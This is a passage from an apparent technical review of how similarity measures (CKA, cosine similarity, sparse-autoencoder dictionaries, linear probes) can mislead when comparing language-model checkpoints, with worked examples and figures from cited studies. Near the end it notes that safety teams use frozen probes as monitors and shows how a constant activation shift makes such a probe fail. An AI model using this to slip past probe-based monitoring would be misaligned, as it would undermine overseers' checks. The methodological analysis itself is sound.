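The measured similarity rises from the first row to the second although the underlying similarity stays the same, so the change is spurious. From the first row to the third, the underlying similarity falls by more than half but the measured value does not change, so its stability is spurious.

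Neighboring checkpoints usually have a CKA close to 1, and the chance level makes them look more similar than they are. The formula implies that the measured distance, $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, equals the true distance multiplied by $n/(n+D)$. If $D$ grows from 50 to 200 and the researcher uses 200 inputs, this factor falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The representation would then appear to change 37.5 percent less per step even if it kept changing at the same rate, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had settled. Such a shift is plausible, given the growth in dimensions that Li and colleagues observed during pretraining. With 20,000 inputs, the same growth in $D$ would change the factor by less than 1 percent.

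### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any similarity measure. It keeps the rows of $X$ in place, shuffles the rows of $Y$, and recomputes the score at least 200 times. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the resulting scores and the observed score is $s$, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A score that shuffled data often reach becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. For example, if $s=0.75$ and $\tau=0.5$, the calibrated score is 0.5. For linear CKA with 200 shuffles, the correction takes about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

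Gröger and colleagues compared image models within two families, using the same 1,024 images. The threshold rose with the combined width of the two models, as the theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.88. For linear CKA, the calibrated scores agreed closely with the debiased scores.

The shuffling has to account for how the researcher collected the inputs. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so shuffling all tokens freely destroys the similarities within each text as well as the match between checkpoints. This can make the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. For text, this could mean swapping whole passages of equal length.

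Searching over layers raises the chance level further. If a researcher compares every layer of one model with every layer of another and reports the highest score, that score is expected to be higher than the expected score of any single pair, even when the models' representations are unrelated. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers, take the maximum again, and set the threshold from the distribution of these maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum still inflated the result.

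### Do larger models converge?

Gröger and colleagues used this calibration to reexamine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Part of the evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of image models. But larger models are usually wider and deeper, and both properties raise the chance level.

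The paper compares 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned images and takes the highest score over all pairs of layers. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its similarity to the image models. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
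| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in neighbor overlap remained because the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of width. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs or even on the distances between neighbors.

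A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still above zero, so it is fair to say that convergence "largely" disappeared, but not that it disappeared entirely. After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbor overlap.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of the maximum over layers grows with effective dimension, so calibration subtracts more from models with higher effective dimension. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, they found that calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from the features of each model on its own. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend with language-model size kept its sign after calibration.

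Calibrating a maximum can give a misleading score. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, and another has a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. Ignoring random variation, the maximum score is 0.50 and the maximum chance level is 0.40, so the calibrated maximum is $0.10/0.60\approx0.17$. Calibrated alone, the first pair would score $0.40/0.90\approx0.44$. If the second pair's CKA rises to 0.48 and its chance level to 0.45, the calibrated maximum falls to 0.09, even though the first pair is unchanged and still has the highest CKA.

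The figures for debiased CKA also support this. Debiasing already removes most of the effect of width, but calibration still eliminated the trend. Much of that drop therefore probably came from the correction for searching over layers, so whether large models converge globally remains open. Researchers comparing checkpoints of one run can avoid this dispute by comparing the same layer in each, such as layer 10 with layer 10, and calibrating that pair alone.

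Two neighbor overlaps are comparable only if they use the same number of inputs and the same number of nearest neighbors, $k$, or at least the same ratio of $k$ to inputs. If $k$ is fixed at ten, for example, adding inputs brings an input's nearest neighbors closer to it, so the overlap measures agreement at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of a reported collapse in neighbor overlap on larger evaluation sets to this effect. They found that the overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

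### Testing similarity against function

A measure can be zero when it should be and still fail to respond to the changes that matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, one after another, starting with those of lowest variance. At different stages of deletion, they trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted the damage as detected by a measure once the measured distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

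CKA passed this threshold only after 97 percent of the components were deleted, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent (chance is 50 percent). Procrustes distance passed it with about 85 percent deleted and accuracy at 70 percent. A version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions passed it with about 55 percent deleted and accuracy at 75 percent.

The cause is that CKA squares the variances. If we keep only some of the components, the CKA between the original and the reduced representation is

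$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$. Suppose one component has variance 10 and a hundred others have variance 0.1 each, so that the hundred small ones hold half of the total variance. Deleting all of them reduces CKA only to $\sqrt{100/101}\approx0.995$. The squared Procrustes distance, which depends on the variances themselves and not their squares, is 0.59 on its scale from 0 to 2.

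Li and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-1B showed that the largest components can be the ones that matter least to a model's answers. For that model, CKA would give those components the most weight.

Weighted CCA had the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues found that, under weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random initializations were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA separated the layers much better. CCA treats low-variance directions the same as high-variance ones, and the low-variance directions differ most between training runs.

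To make the comparison more systematic, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations, chose the best-performing one in each set as a reference, and computed how much every other representation differed from it, both in function and according to each similarity measure. A good measure should rank the representations in an order similar to their ranking by functional difference. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models.

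| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Sentiment probe accuracy | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe accuracy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading word overlap | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
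| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The third row is the closest to a comparison of checkpoints, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT. They performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The similarity measures partly reflected this difference, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary sentences. Still, a correlation of 0.46 is too low for a high CKA to rule out an important change in behavior.

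Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three measures in these tests, and it has the same invariances as CKA once both sets of activations have the same total size. It is a sensible second measure to report for checkpoints. But Gröger and colleagues found that its chance level also depends on width and sample size, so it needs the same calibration.

### Changing CKA without changing behavior

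CKA can also fall when a model's behavior has hardly changed. Murphy and colleagues summarize work that Davari and colleagues began publishing in 2022, showing that shifting the activations of a subset of inputs can change CKA substantially. Someone could change the score almost at will without changing what the network does.

A few inputs can strongly influence CKA because activations very far from the rest dominate the table of inner products in the formula. Suppose a researcher compares checkpoints on 1,000 separate texts, and the later checkpoint moves one text's activation very far from the others. If that activation was of typical length before, CKA falls to about $\sqrt{\hat D_X}/(n-1)$, where $\hat D_X$ is the participation ratio at the earlier checkpoint. With $\hat D_X=100$, this is 0.01, even though the activations of the other 999 texts are unchanged.

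A few very large activations can also hide a change between checkpoints. Suppose a sample has 1,000 tokens from ten texts, and at both checkpoints the first tokens of the texts have activations of length 100 in one direction, while the other activations have length 1. CKA would be above 0.999 even if training had replaced the other 990 activations with unrelated ones. Shuffling would show that such a score is unlikely to arise by chance, but it wouldn't show that the score comes from only ten tokens. Because the first token's vector became very long early in Pythia's training, a CKA curve that includes first tokens could drop around that point and then stay near 1 afterward. Researchers can check for this by leaving out first tokens or scaling every activation to length 1.

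Training can also be designed to lower CKA. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of models one after another and penalized each new model for high CKA between its activations and those of an earlier model. The aim was to make each model learn something different, so that their combined predictions would generalize better to unfamiliar data.

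The penalty worked for image classifiers. A probe on the combined representations of the penalized models reached 35.7 percent accuracy on a new set of images, compared with 29.8 percent for models trained without the penalty. In small language models, the penalty reduced the CKA between activations, but the combined models predicted unfamiliar text no better than models trained without it, with an error of 7.69 compared with 7.68.

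Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. The main evidence is that the gradients of the prediction task still had a high CKA between models. This evidence is indirect, and the CKA may be high by chance. The training penalty compared batches of only 64 sequences, and with so few examples, even unrelated gradients would have a high ordinary CKA if they varied in many directions. Comparing the predicted probabilities would test the conclusion directly. However, the gradient CKA did fall for the image classifiers, so it can detect a difference, and the unchanged error on unfamiliar text also supports the conclusion.

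The chance level may also explain how a model can satisfy such a penalty so easily. Ordinary CKA on 64 inputs falls if the activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, because this lowers the chance level. A model could concentrate its variance by enlarging activations along a few directions that later layers barely use. Yunis compared models from separate training runs, and ordinary runs have no penalty on CKA, so the result is evidence about what CKA can miss, not about how often it is misleading when used to compare checkpoints.

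Other measures of representational change have the same limitation. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that how far a model's representations drifted, measured by Euclidean distance, did not track how safely the model behaved.

A more direct approach is to test whether one model can use another's activations. In model stitching, a researcher feeds activations from the early layers of one network into the later layers of another, through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) warns that this can overstate similarity, because networks that rely on different cues in an image can still work together once the connection has been trained. Checkpoints of one run often share coordinates, which allows a stricter test. A researcher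 can insert the earlier checkpoint's activations into the later one without a trained connection, and compare the outputs with those of the intact later checkpoint. If they match, the later layers can use the old activations as they are. If they don't, the researcher can test whether rotating the activations restores the outputs.

### Annealing and unnormalized dependence scores

Some researchers report only the numerator of CKA. Divided by $(n-1)^2$, this is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two sets of activations depend on each other. Without CKA's denominator, HSIC changes with the scale of the activations. Multiplying both sets by $s$ multiplies linear HSIC by $s^4$, so shortening all activations by 24 percent cuts the score to about a third, and shortening them by 44 percent cuts it to about a tenth.

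This matters for models with built-in concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train language models that make their predictions partly through a set of concepts with human-readable names. Whatever those concepts don't capture goes through other channels. They track how cleanly a model separates its known concepts from its unknown ones, along with how accurately it predicts concepts, how much of its prediction passes through them, and how well they match their labels.

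The scaling study includes annealing each checkpoint. Annealing is a final stretch of training in which the learning rate falls toward zero, which usually lowers the model's error noticeably. Suppose a researcher used HSIC to measure how separate the known and unknown concepts were before and after annealing. If annealing shortened the activations in both channels, the HSIC score could fall severalfold while concept accuracy and the share of the prediction that passes through concepts barely moved, because neither depends on the activations' overall scale. The researcher might then report that annealing had made the concepts much more independent.

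Part of such a fall may be a real decline in the dependence between the known and unknown channels, rather than an effect of normalization. Annealing changes the model's weights and predictions. Some models of this type also train with a loss that pushes the two channels apart, and annealing may reduce that loss along with the rest.

Reporting CKA next to HSIC helps separate changes in activation length from changes in alignment. Suppose HSIC falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and the activations in both channels become 20 percent shorter. The change in length explains a factor of $0.8^4\approx0.41$, which leaves a factor of about 0.49. If the variance in each channel keeps the same distribution over directions, CKA has therefore roughly halved. The change in length alone would have left CKA unchanged. The researcher would still need to compare the chance levels at both checkpoints, because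 a fall in effective dimension can lower CKA even if the channels are as closely related as before.

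## Cosine similarity before and after subtracting the mean

Researchers often compare two activations, or two directions learned by an interpretability tool, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, and rotating both vectors together doesn't change it. But the angle is measured at the origin, so adding the same vector to both $x$ and $y$ usually changes the cosine. This matters because the activations of language models tend to lie far to one side of the origin.

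### How a shared offset raises the cosine

Suppose two inputs have activations $(1,m)$ and $(-1,m)$. They share the offset $m$ in the second coordinate and differ only in the first. Their cosine similarity is $(m^2-1)/(m^2+1)$.

| Shared offset $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The difference between the two activations is $(2,0)$ in every column. If training increased $m$ from 1 to 3, the cosine would rise from 0 to 0.8, and a researcher might report that the model had come to treat the two inputs as similar.

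The same effect determines the average cosine over many activations. If $n$ activations $x_i$ all have length $L$ and their mean is $\mu$, the average over all pairs, counting each activation with itself, is

$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{L^2}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{L^2}=R^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the length of the mean divided by the length of an activation. The formula remains a good approximation when lengths vary a little. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured a ratio of 0.95 for descriptions of 169 demographic groups in Mistral-7B. This predicts an average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of $1-0.95^2\approx0.10$, and the median distance at the layer Robbani examined was 0.10.

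The offset can grow during training. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked $R$ through the training of a Qwen3-0.6B model, using the root mean square for the length of an activation. $R$ generally rose, most clearly in the early and middle layers. A rise in $R$ from 0.5 to 0.8 would by itself raise the average cosine from 0.25 to 0.64.

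Comparisons between layers have the same problem. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports how far a token type's average vector typically is from the overall mean in GPT-2. This distance is about 0.8 times the length of the overall mean in the early and middle layers, but only 0.3 times at the last layer. By the formula above, the average cosine would rise from roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

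A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a null baseline. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between randomly chosen activations in 21 language models, at the layers where languages mixed most. In some of these models, two activations with a cosine of 0.9 are less alike than the average random pair. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) cites a related warning that a cosine threshold learned for one model may not suit another.

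Whether the origin is arbitrary depends on which vectors we compare. It is arbitrary for output embeddings, the vectors that turn a final activation $h$ into one logit per token, as long as the model doesn't also use them as input embeddings. Adding the same vector $v$ to all of them adds $v\cdot h$ to every logit, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that output embeddings share such an offset, and that it comes from how the Adam optimizer uses its running average of squared gradients.

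RMSNorm rescales each residual-stream activation according to its length, so the model's computation depends on where the origin is. In a stream of width $d$, the squared distance between two normalized activations is $2d(1-\cos(x,y))$. A growing offset raises the cosine and so brings the next layer's inputs closer together, but that layer's weights can compensate by amplifying the remaining differences. The rise in raw cosine is therefore not evidence that the model has become worse at distinguishing the inputs.

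### The archetypal autoencoder dispute

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers interpret these directions as features of the model. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn quite different dictionaries, so it is unclear which features are real. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal sparse autoencoders, which restrict each direction to a weighted average of cluster centers found in the activations, and reported that the dictionaries were more stable from run to run.

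*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this stability mainly to the starting point. An archetypal dictionary has the form $D=WC$, where the rows of $C$ are cluster centers and each row of $W$ contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Training begins with $W$ as the identity matrix, and the clustering procedure returns the same centers every time. Both runs therefore start with the same dictionary, $D=C$, so the distance between their dictionaries is zero before training.

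Brzozowski and Chung call two runs stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training. They use "stabilization" only for runs whose dictionaries start out different and become more similar, because only this shows that the data favor a particular dictionary. To test for stabilization, they trained pairs of autoencoders on centered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Throughout training, they measured the average cosine distance from each direction in one dictionary to the nearest direction in the other.

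The pair of archetypal autoencoders with a shared start stayed at a distance of zero. Archetypal autoencoders with different random starts were about 0.88 apart at first and still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary autoencoders with random starts ended about 0.17 apart.

The ordinary and archetypal pairs probably converged at closer rates than Brzozowski and Chung describe. They put the archetypal pair's rate at roughly half the ordinary pair's, and the archetypal pair did end twice as far apart. But two random dictionaries of this size, with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, are about 0.87 apart. From that starting distance, the ordinary pair would have moved about 0.70 closer together and the archetypal pair 0.53.

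A second experiment separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. It used Pythia-160M and DINOv2, an image model, and matched each direction in one dictionary to exactly one direction in the other before averaging the cosine distances.

| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Final distance, DINOv2 | Final distance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
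| Archetypal | Cluster centers | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Cluster centers | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary autoencoders that started from the cluster centers agreed with one another more closely than archetypal ones did, and reconstructed the activations better. So the archetypal constraint was not needed for stability here. It might still help elsewhere, since the evidence covers only one layer of one small language model, images of rabbits, and one choice of training settings.

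The activations also had a nonzero mean, a separate problem that raised the cosine similarity between cluster centers. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardizing each coordinate, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

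They conclude that the offset makes any two centers look 0.30 to 0.36 closer than they are. This is right for unrelated centers but too large for similar ones. Suppose the offset accounts for a share $r$ of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to it and have a cosine of $c$ with each other. The raw cosine is then

$$r+(1-r)\,c ,$$

so the raw distance is $(1-r)(1-c)$. With $r=0.36$, every distance shrinks by 36 percent, and a true distance of 0.35 becomes 0.22.

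The shared start explains the archetypal result without this effect, because identical dictionaries have a distance of zero wherever the origin is. But $r$ can change between checkpoints. If it grew from 0.36 to 0.8, the same underlying difference would produce less than a third of the earlier distance.

The distinction between stability and stabilization also applies to checkpoints. Successive checkpoints of one run share a starting point, so high similarity between them may mean only that training changed the model very little in the interval. It does not show that a run with a different starting point would reach the same representation.

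### What centering forces the average to be

Centering creates an artifact of its own. Take $K$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ and subtract their mean from each, so that they sum to zero. Suppose the centered vectors all have the same length $L>0$, and let $\bar c$ be the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors. Expanding the squared length of the sum gives $K$ products of a vector with itself and $K(K-1)$ products of different vectors:

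$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k v_k\Big\rVert^2=KL^2+K(K-1)L^2\,\bar c ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar c=-\frac1{K-1}.$$

After subtracting the mean, the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors is −0.5 for three vectors and −0.11 for ten, whatever the vectors represent. For two vectors it is always −1. For example, if a researcher averages the activations for true sentences and for false sentences separately, then subtracts the midpoint from each average, the two resulting vectors point in exactly opposite directions at every checkpoint, including one with random weights.

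Abrahao (2026) proves this identity in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and explains how it invalidated a claim in an earlier version of the paper. In image classifiers, late training can spread the classes' average activations until every pair is separated by the same, widest possible angle. Abrahao had reported a similar arrangement for ten categories of tokens in language models, because their average cosine was about −0.10, close to the −0.11 expected for that arrangement. But random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better. Abrahao withdrew the earlier version after an internal audit.

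The spread of the cosines is more informative than their average. The vectors $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, and so do four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. But the individual cosines are either −1 or 0 in the first set and all −1/3 in the second. Abrahao recommends reporting this spread and comparing it with an explicit null baseline.

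The identity also weakens one inference by Brzozowski and Chung, who consider the centered averages of 0.002 and −0.001 consistent with cluster centers spread evenly in all directions. With 4,096 centers of equal length, subtracting their own mean would give an average of −0.0002 even if half of them pointed one way and half the opposite way. Their centers probably vary in length, and they subtracted the mean activation rather than the mean of the centers, but the average would still tend to be close to zero. The raw average of 0.362 does measure the size of the offset.

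In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed vectors for 21 emotions in twelve models and subtracted their mean. For each model, Jeong chose the layer with the lowest average cosine between emotions, treating it as the layer where the emotions were most separated. No set of 21 vectors can have an average below −0.05, and centered vectors reach that minimum whenever their lengths are equal. The rule may therefore have favored layers where the vectors had similar lengths. Jeong's main results are less exposed to this problem because they compare models by their pattern of individual cosines, which subtracting the mean leaves mostly unconstrained.

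Centered average cosines can stay flat over training while the categories change substantially. Abrahao instead measures the share of variance that lies between categories, which does not depend on the origin, the rotation or the overall scale. In Pythia models, this share peaked at 0.15 to 0.21 within the first thousand steps and fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 by mid-training. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. In OLMo-2-1B, the share also peaked, declined and partly recovered, including when Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech.

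Abrahao's curve for Pythia-2.8B also gave a false impression of stability. It was flat because all eight downloaded "checkpoints" were copies of the final model.

### When centering changes the result

Robbani's study shows why an improvement after centering needs further checking. It tested whether the distances between demographic groups inside Mistral-7B correlate with the distances between those groups' real survey answers. Each group combined two attributes, such as an age range and a political party.

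| Pairs of groups included | Correlation, raw cosine | Correlation after centering |
|---|---|---|
| All 169 groups pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party only | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income only | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion only | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centering raised the pooled correlation by more than half but lowered the correlation within all three sets of groups that Robbani tested separately. The pooled data include pairs of groups defined by different attributes, such as an age-and-party group and a race-and-religion group. Robbani concludes that centering only aligned the scales of these different sets, and therefore uses raw cosines. A researcher who had seen only the pooled figures would have concluded that centering revealed hidden structure. The same could happen with a test set that mixes languages or topics, so checking the result within each language or topic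 is worthwhile.

In other studies, centering made almost no difference. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, used cosine nearest neighbors to identify which of 30 personas a chat model was playing. Pairs of random activations had average cosines of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.21 in the three models tested, but centering still changed the AUC (where 0.5 is chance) by less than 0.005. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the same mean from every language, a neighbor-based measure of how much languages mix changed by only 0.003 on average.

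Both studies relied on nearest neighbors, which depend on the order of the cosines, not their level. If all activations have length $L$, then $\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2L^2(1-\cos(x,y))$, so the nearest neighbor by cosine is also the nearest by Euclidean distance. Subtracting a common vector leaves every distance unchanged. The activation lengths in Sun and colleagues' models varied by only about 10 percent around their mean, which probably explains their result. An offset does much more harm to average cosines and fixed thresholds than to nearest neighbors.

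Even after centering, activations can vary far more along a few directions than along the rest. In several of Holmström and colleagues' models, two principal components accounted for 98 percent of the variance at the layers where languages appeared to mix most. A probe using only those components identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining directions was 96 to 99 percent accurate. A centered cosine at such a layer would depend mostly on the two components that carry no information about language.

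### Which mean to subtract

Raw cosines suit claims about how far apart the inputs to the next normalized layer are. Centered cosines are better for claims about which inputs resemble each other relative to a typical input, especially if the claims compare levels of similarity between checkpoints. In either case, Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average raw cosine between random activations at each checkpoint, which shows whether the offset has changed.

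The mean has to be subtracted from the vectors before their cosines are computed. Jeong points out that subtracting a constant baseline from a finished table of similarities cannot change its correlation with another table, because such a shift affects neither Pearson nor rank correlation.

The mean should come from a large reference set of texts, the same at every checkpoint, rather than from only the few vectors being compared. For example, if the mean is the midpoint of the vectors for "true" and "false", their cosine after subtraction is always −1, whereas with a mean from 10,000 varied texts it can change during training.

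The mean should also exclude the very long first-token activations. Suppose that in texts of 100 tokens, the first activation has length 1,000 and the others have length 1 and unrelated directions. The mean then has a length of about 10 and points in the first token's direction. Subtracting it gives all the ordinary tokens a shared offset, which raises their average cosine from about 0 to 0.99. Centering on all tokens could therefore create a sudden jump in similarity when the long first-token activation appears during training.

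A researcher comparing two checkpoints can subtract each checkpoint's own mean or subtract one common mean from both. Suppose the mean activation moves along one axis from distance 1 to distance 3 from the origin, while each input keeps the same deviation from the mean, of length 1 and perpendicular to that axis. Suppose also that two unrelated inputs have deviations perpendicular to each other.

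| Mean subtracted | Unrelated inputs, earlier checkpoint | Unrelated inputs, later checkpoint | Same input at both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Earlier checkpoint's mean from both | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average of the two means from both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Each checkpoint's own mean | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only subtracting each checkpoint's own mean shows that the arrangement of the inputs stayed the same. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's mean from both leaves an offset in the later checkpoint's vectors, which makes unrelated inputs look increasingly alike. Subtracting the average of the two means leaves opposite offsets in the two checkpoints, so the same input appears unrelated across them. Separate means are therefore the better default for claims about how a model arranges its inputs.

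Subtracting a common mean from both checkpoints is appropriate when the claim includes movement of the whole set of activations. For instance, if fine-tuning shifts the activations for every input by the same amount in the direction of formal language, only the mean changes, and subtracting each checkpoint's own mean removes the shift. A researcher who centers each checkpoint separately can still report how far and in what direction the mean moved alongside the cosines, if the two checkpoints share a coordinate system.

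## Probe accuracy with frozen and refitted probes

A probe tests for one chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful, while cosines and CKA describe how a model arranges its inputs as a whole. Researchers plot probe accuracy over checkpoints to learn when a model began to represent a property, and they usually train a new probe at every checkpoint to do this. Safety teams keep trained probes as monitors for models that continue to change, so they need to test the old probe on later checkpoints. The new and old probes can give very different results for the same pair of checkpoints.

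### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $s(h)=w\cdot h+b$. For a property with two classes, researchers usually fit $w$ and $b$ by logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability of one of the classes, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The fit maximizes the probability of the correct training labels, typically with a penalty on large weights. The model's parameters stay fixed.

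Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of a threshold, usually zero. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Both measures require examples that were not used to train the probe, because in a stream of width 4,096 a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labeling of up to 4,097 activations.

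High accuracy on new examples shows that a linear classifier can read the property from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model computed the property or uses it. *Represented but misread* compared probes with much simpler classifiers on short German chat messages, some written by people and some by AI. The probes separated the two kinds with a median $d'$ of 1.35. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73, and a probe on the average token embedding, before any layer had processed the text, reached 1.48. The information was in the wording, so a probe would succeed on any model that preserves the wording. The models' own answers to the same question were often near or below chance.

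A probe may also be right where the model's answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that the model loses the information on the way to its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the model's logits for the two answers be 0 and $Z-2$. The model always answers 0, because the other logit is −2 or −1. A probe could recover $Z$ from the activations on every error, but $Z$ can also be recovered from the second logit. In the paper's test on the finished Pythia-1.4B, a decoder trained on the final activations predicted the correct answers to the model's errors no better than a decoder trained on the logits.

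### Control tasks and chance levels

A control task keeps the activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones that the model cannot have learned. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, a researcher might give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "river" is always class 3. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing each word's label, and memorization also helps on new sentences because they contain many of the same words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

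Control accuracy can change during training. If accuracy on the real task rises from 0.85 to 0.90 while control accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, selectivity, the difference between the two, falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The later activations may simply make individual words easier to identify.

Shuffling the labels example by example is a weaker check. In *Represented but misread*, this shuffling lowered the average AUC to 0.50, which rules out some errors in the procedure. But it breaks the link between each word and its label, so it cannot measure how much a probe gains from memorizing words.

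When a probe has more than two classes, researchers have to choose which chance level to compare its accuracy with. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's main task, a prompt lists $K$ entities and assigns each a one-word task, then adds distracting text and asks for the task of one entity. The probe reads the answer from the activation at the last token. There are 25 possible tasks, so a random guess is right 4 percent of the time. A probe that detected only which tasks appear in the prompt could guess among those, and would be right 16.7 percent of the time with $K=6$. At the final layer of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy was about 0.38, which is 9.6 times the lower chance level and 2.3 times the higher one.

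In another of their tests, whether there was a result at all depended on the choice of chance baseline. Probes for the final value of a variable in real Python programs were 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values present in the prompt.

The chance level can also change when the label describes the model's own behavior. If a model answers 50% of questions correctly at one checkpoint and 90% at a later one, the accuracy of a probe that always predicts "correct" rises from 50% to 90%, but its AUC stays at 0.5.

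### Old instrument, new instrument

Researchers fit a frozen probe at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to others, which tests whether that probe still works. They train a new refitted probe at each checkpoint, which tests whether the information is still linearly readable. A frozen probe can fail completely while the information remains linearly readable. The simplest cause is a constant shift. For example, further training might add the same vector $v$ to every activation, with $w\cdot v=-4$, where $w$ is the frozen probe's weight vector.

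| Checkpoint | Scores of positive examples | Scores of negative examples | Accuracy at threshold 0 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 | 100% | 1 |
| Later | −3, −2, −1 | −7, −6, −5 | 50% | 1 |

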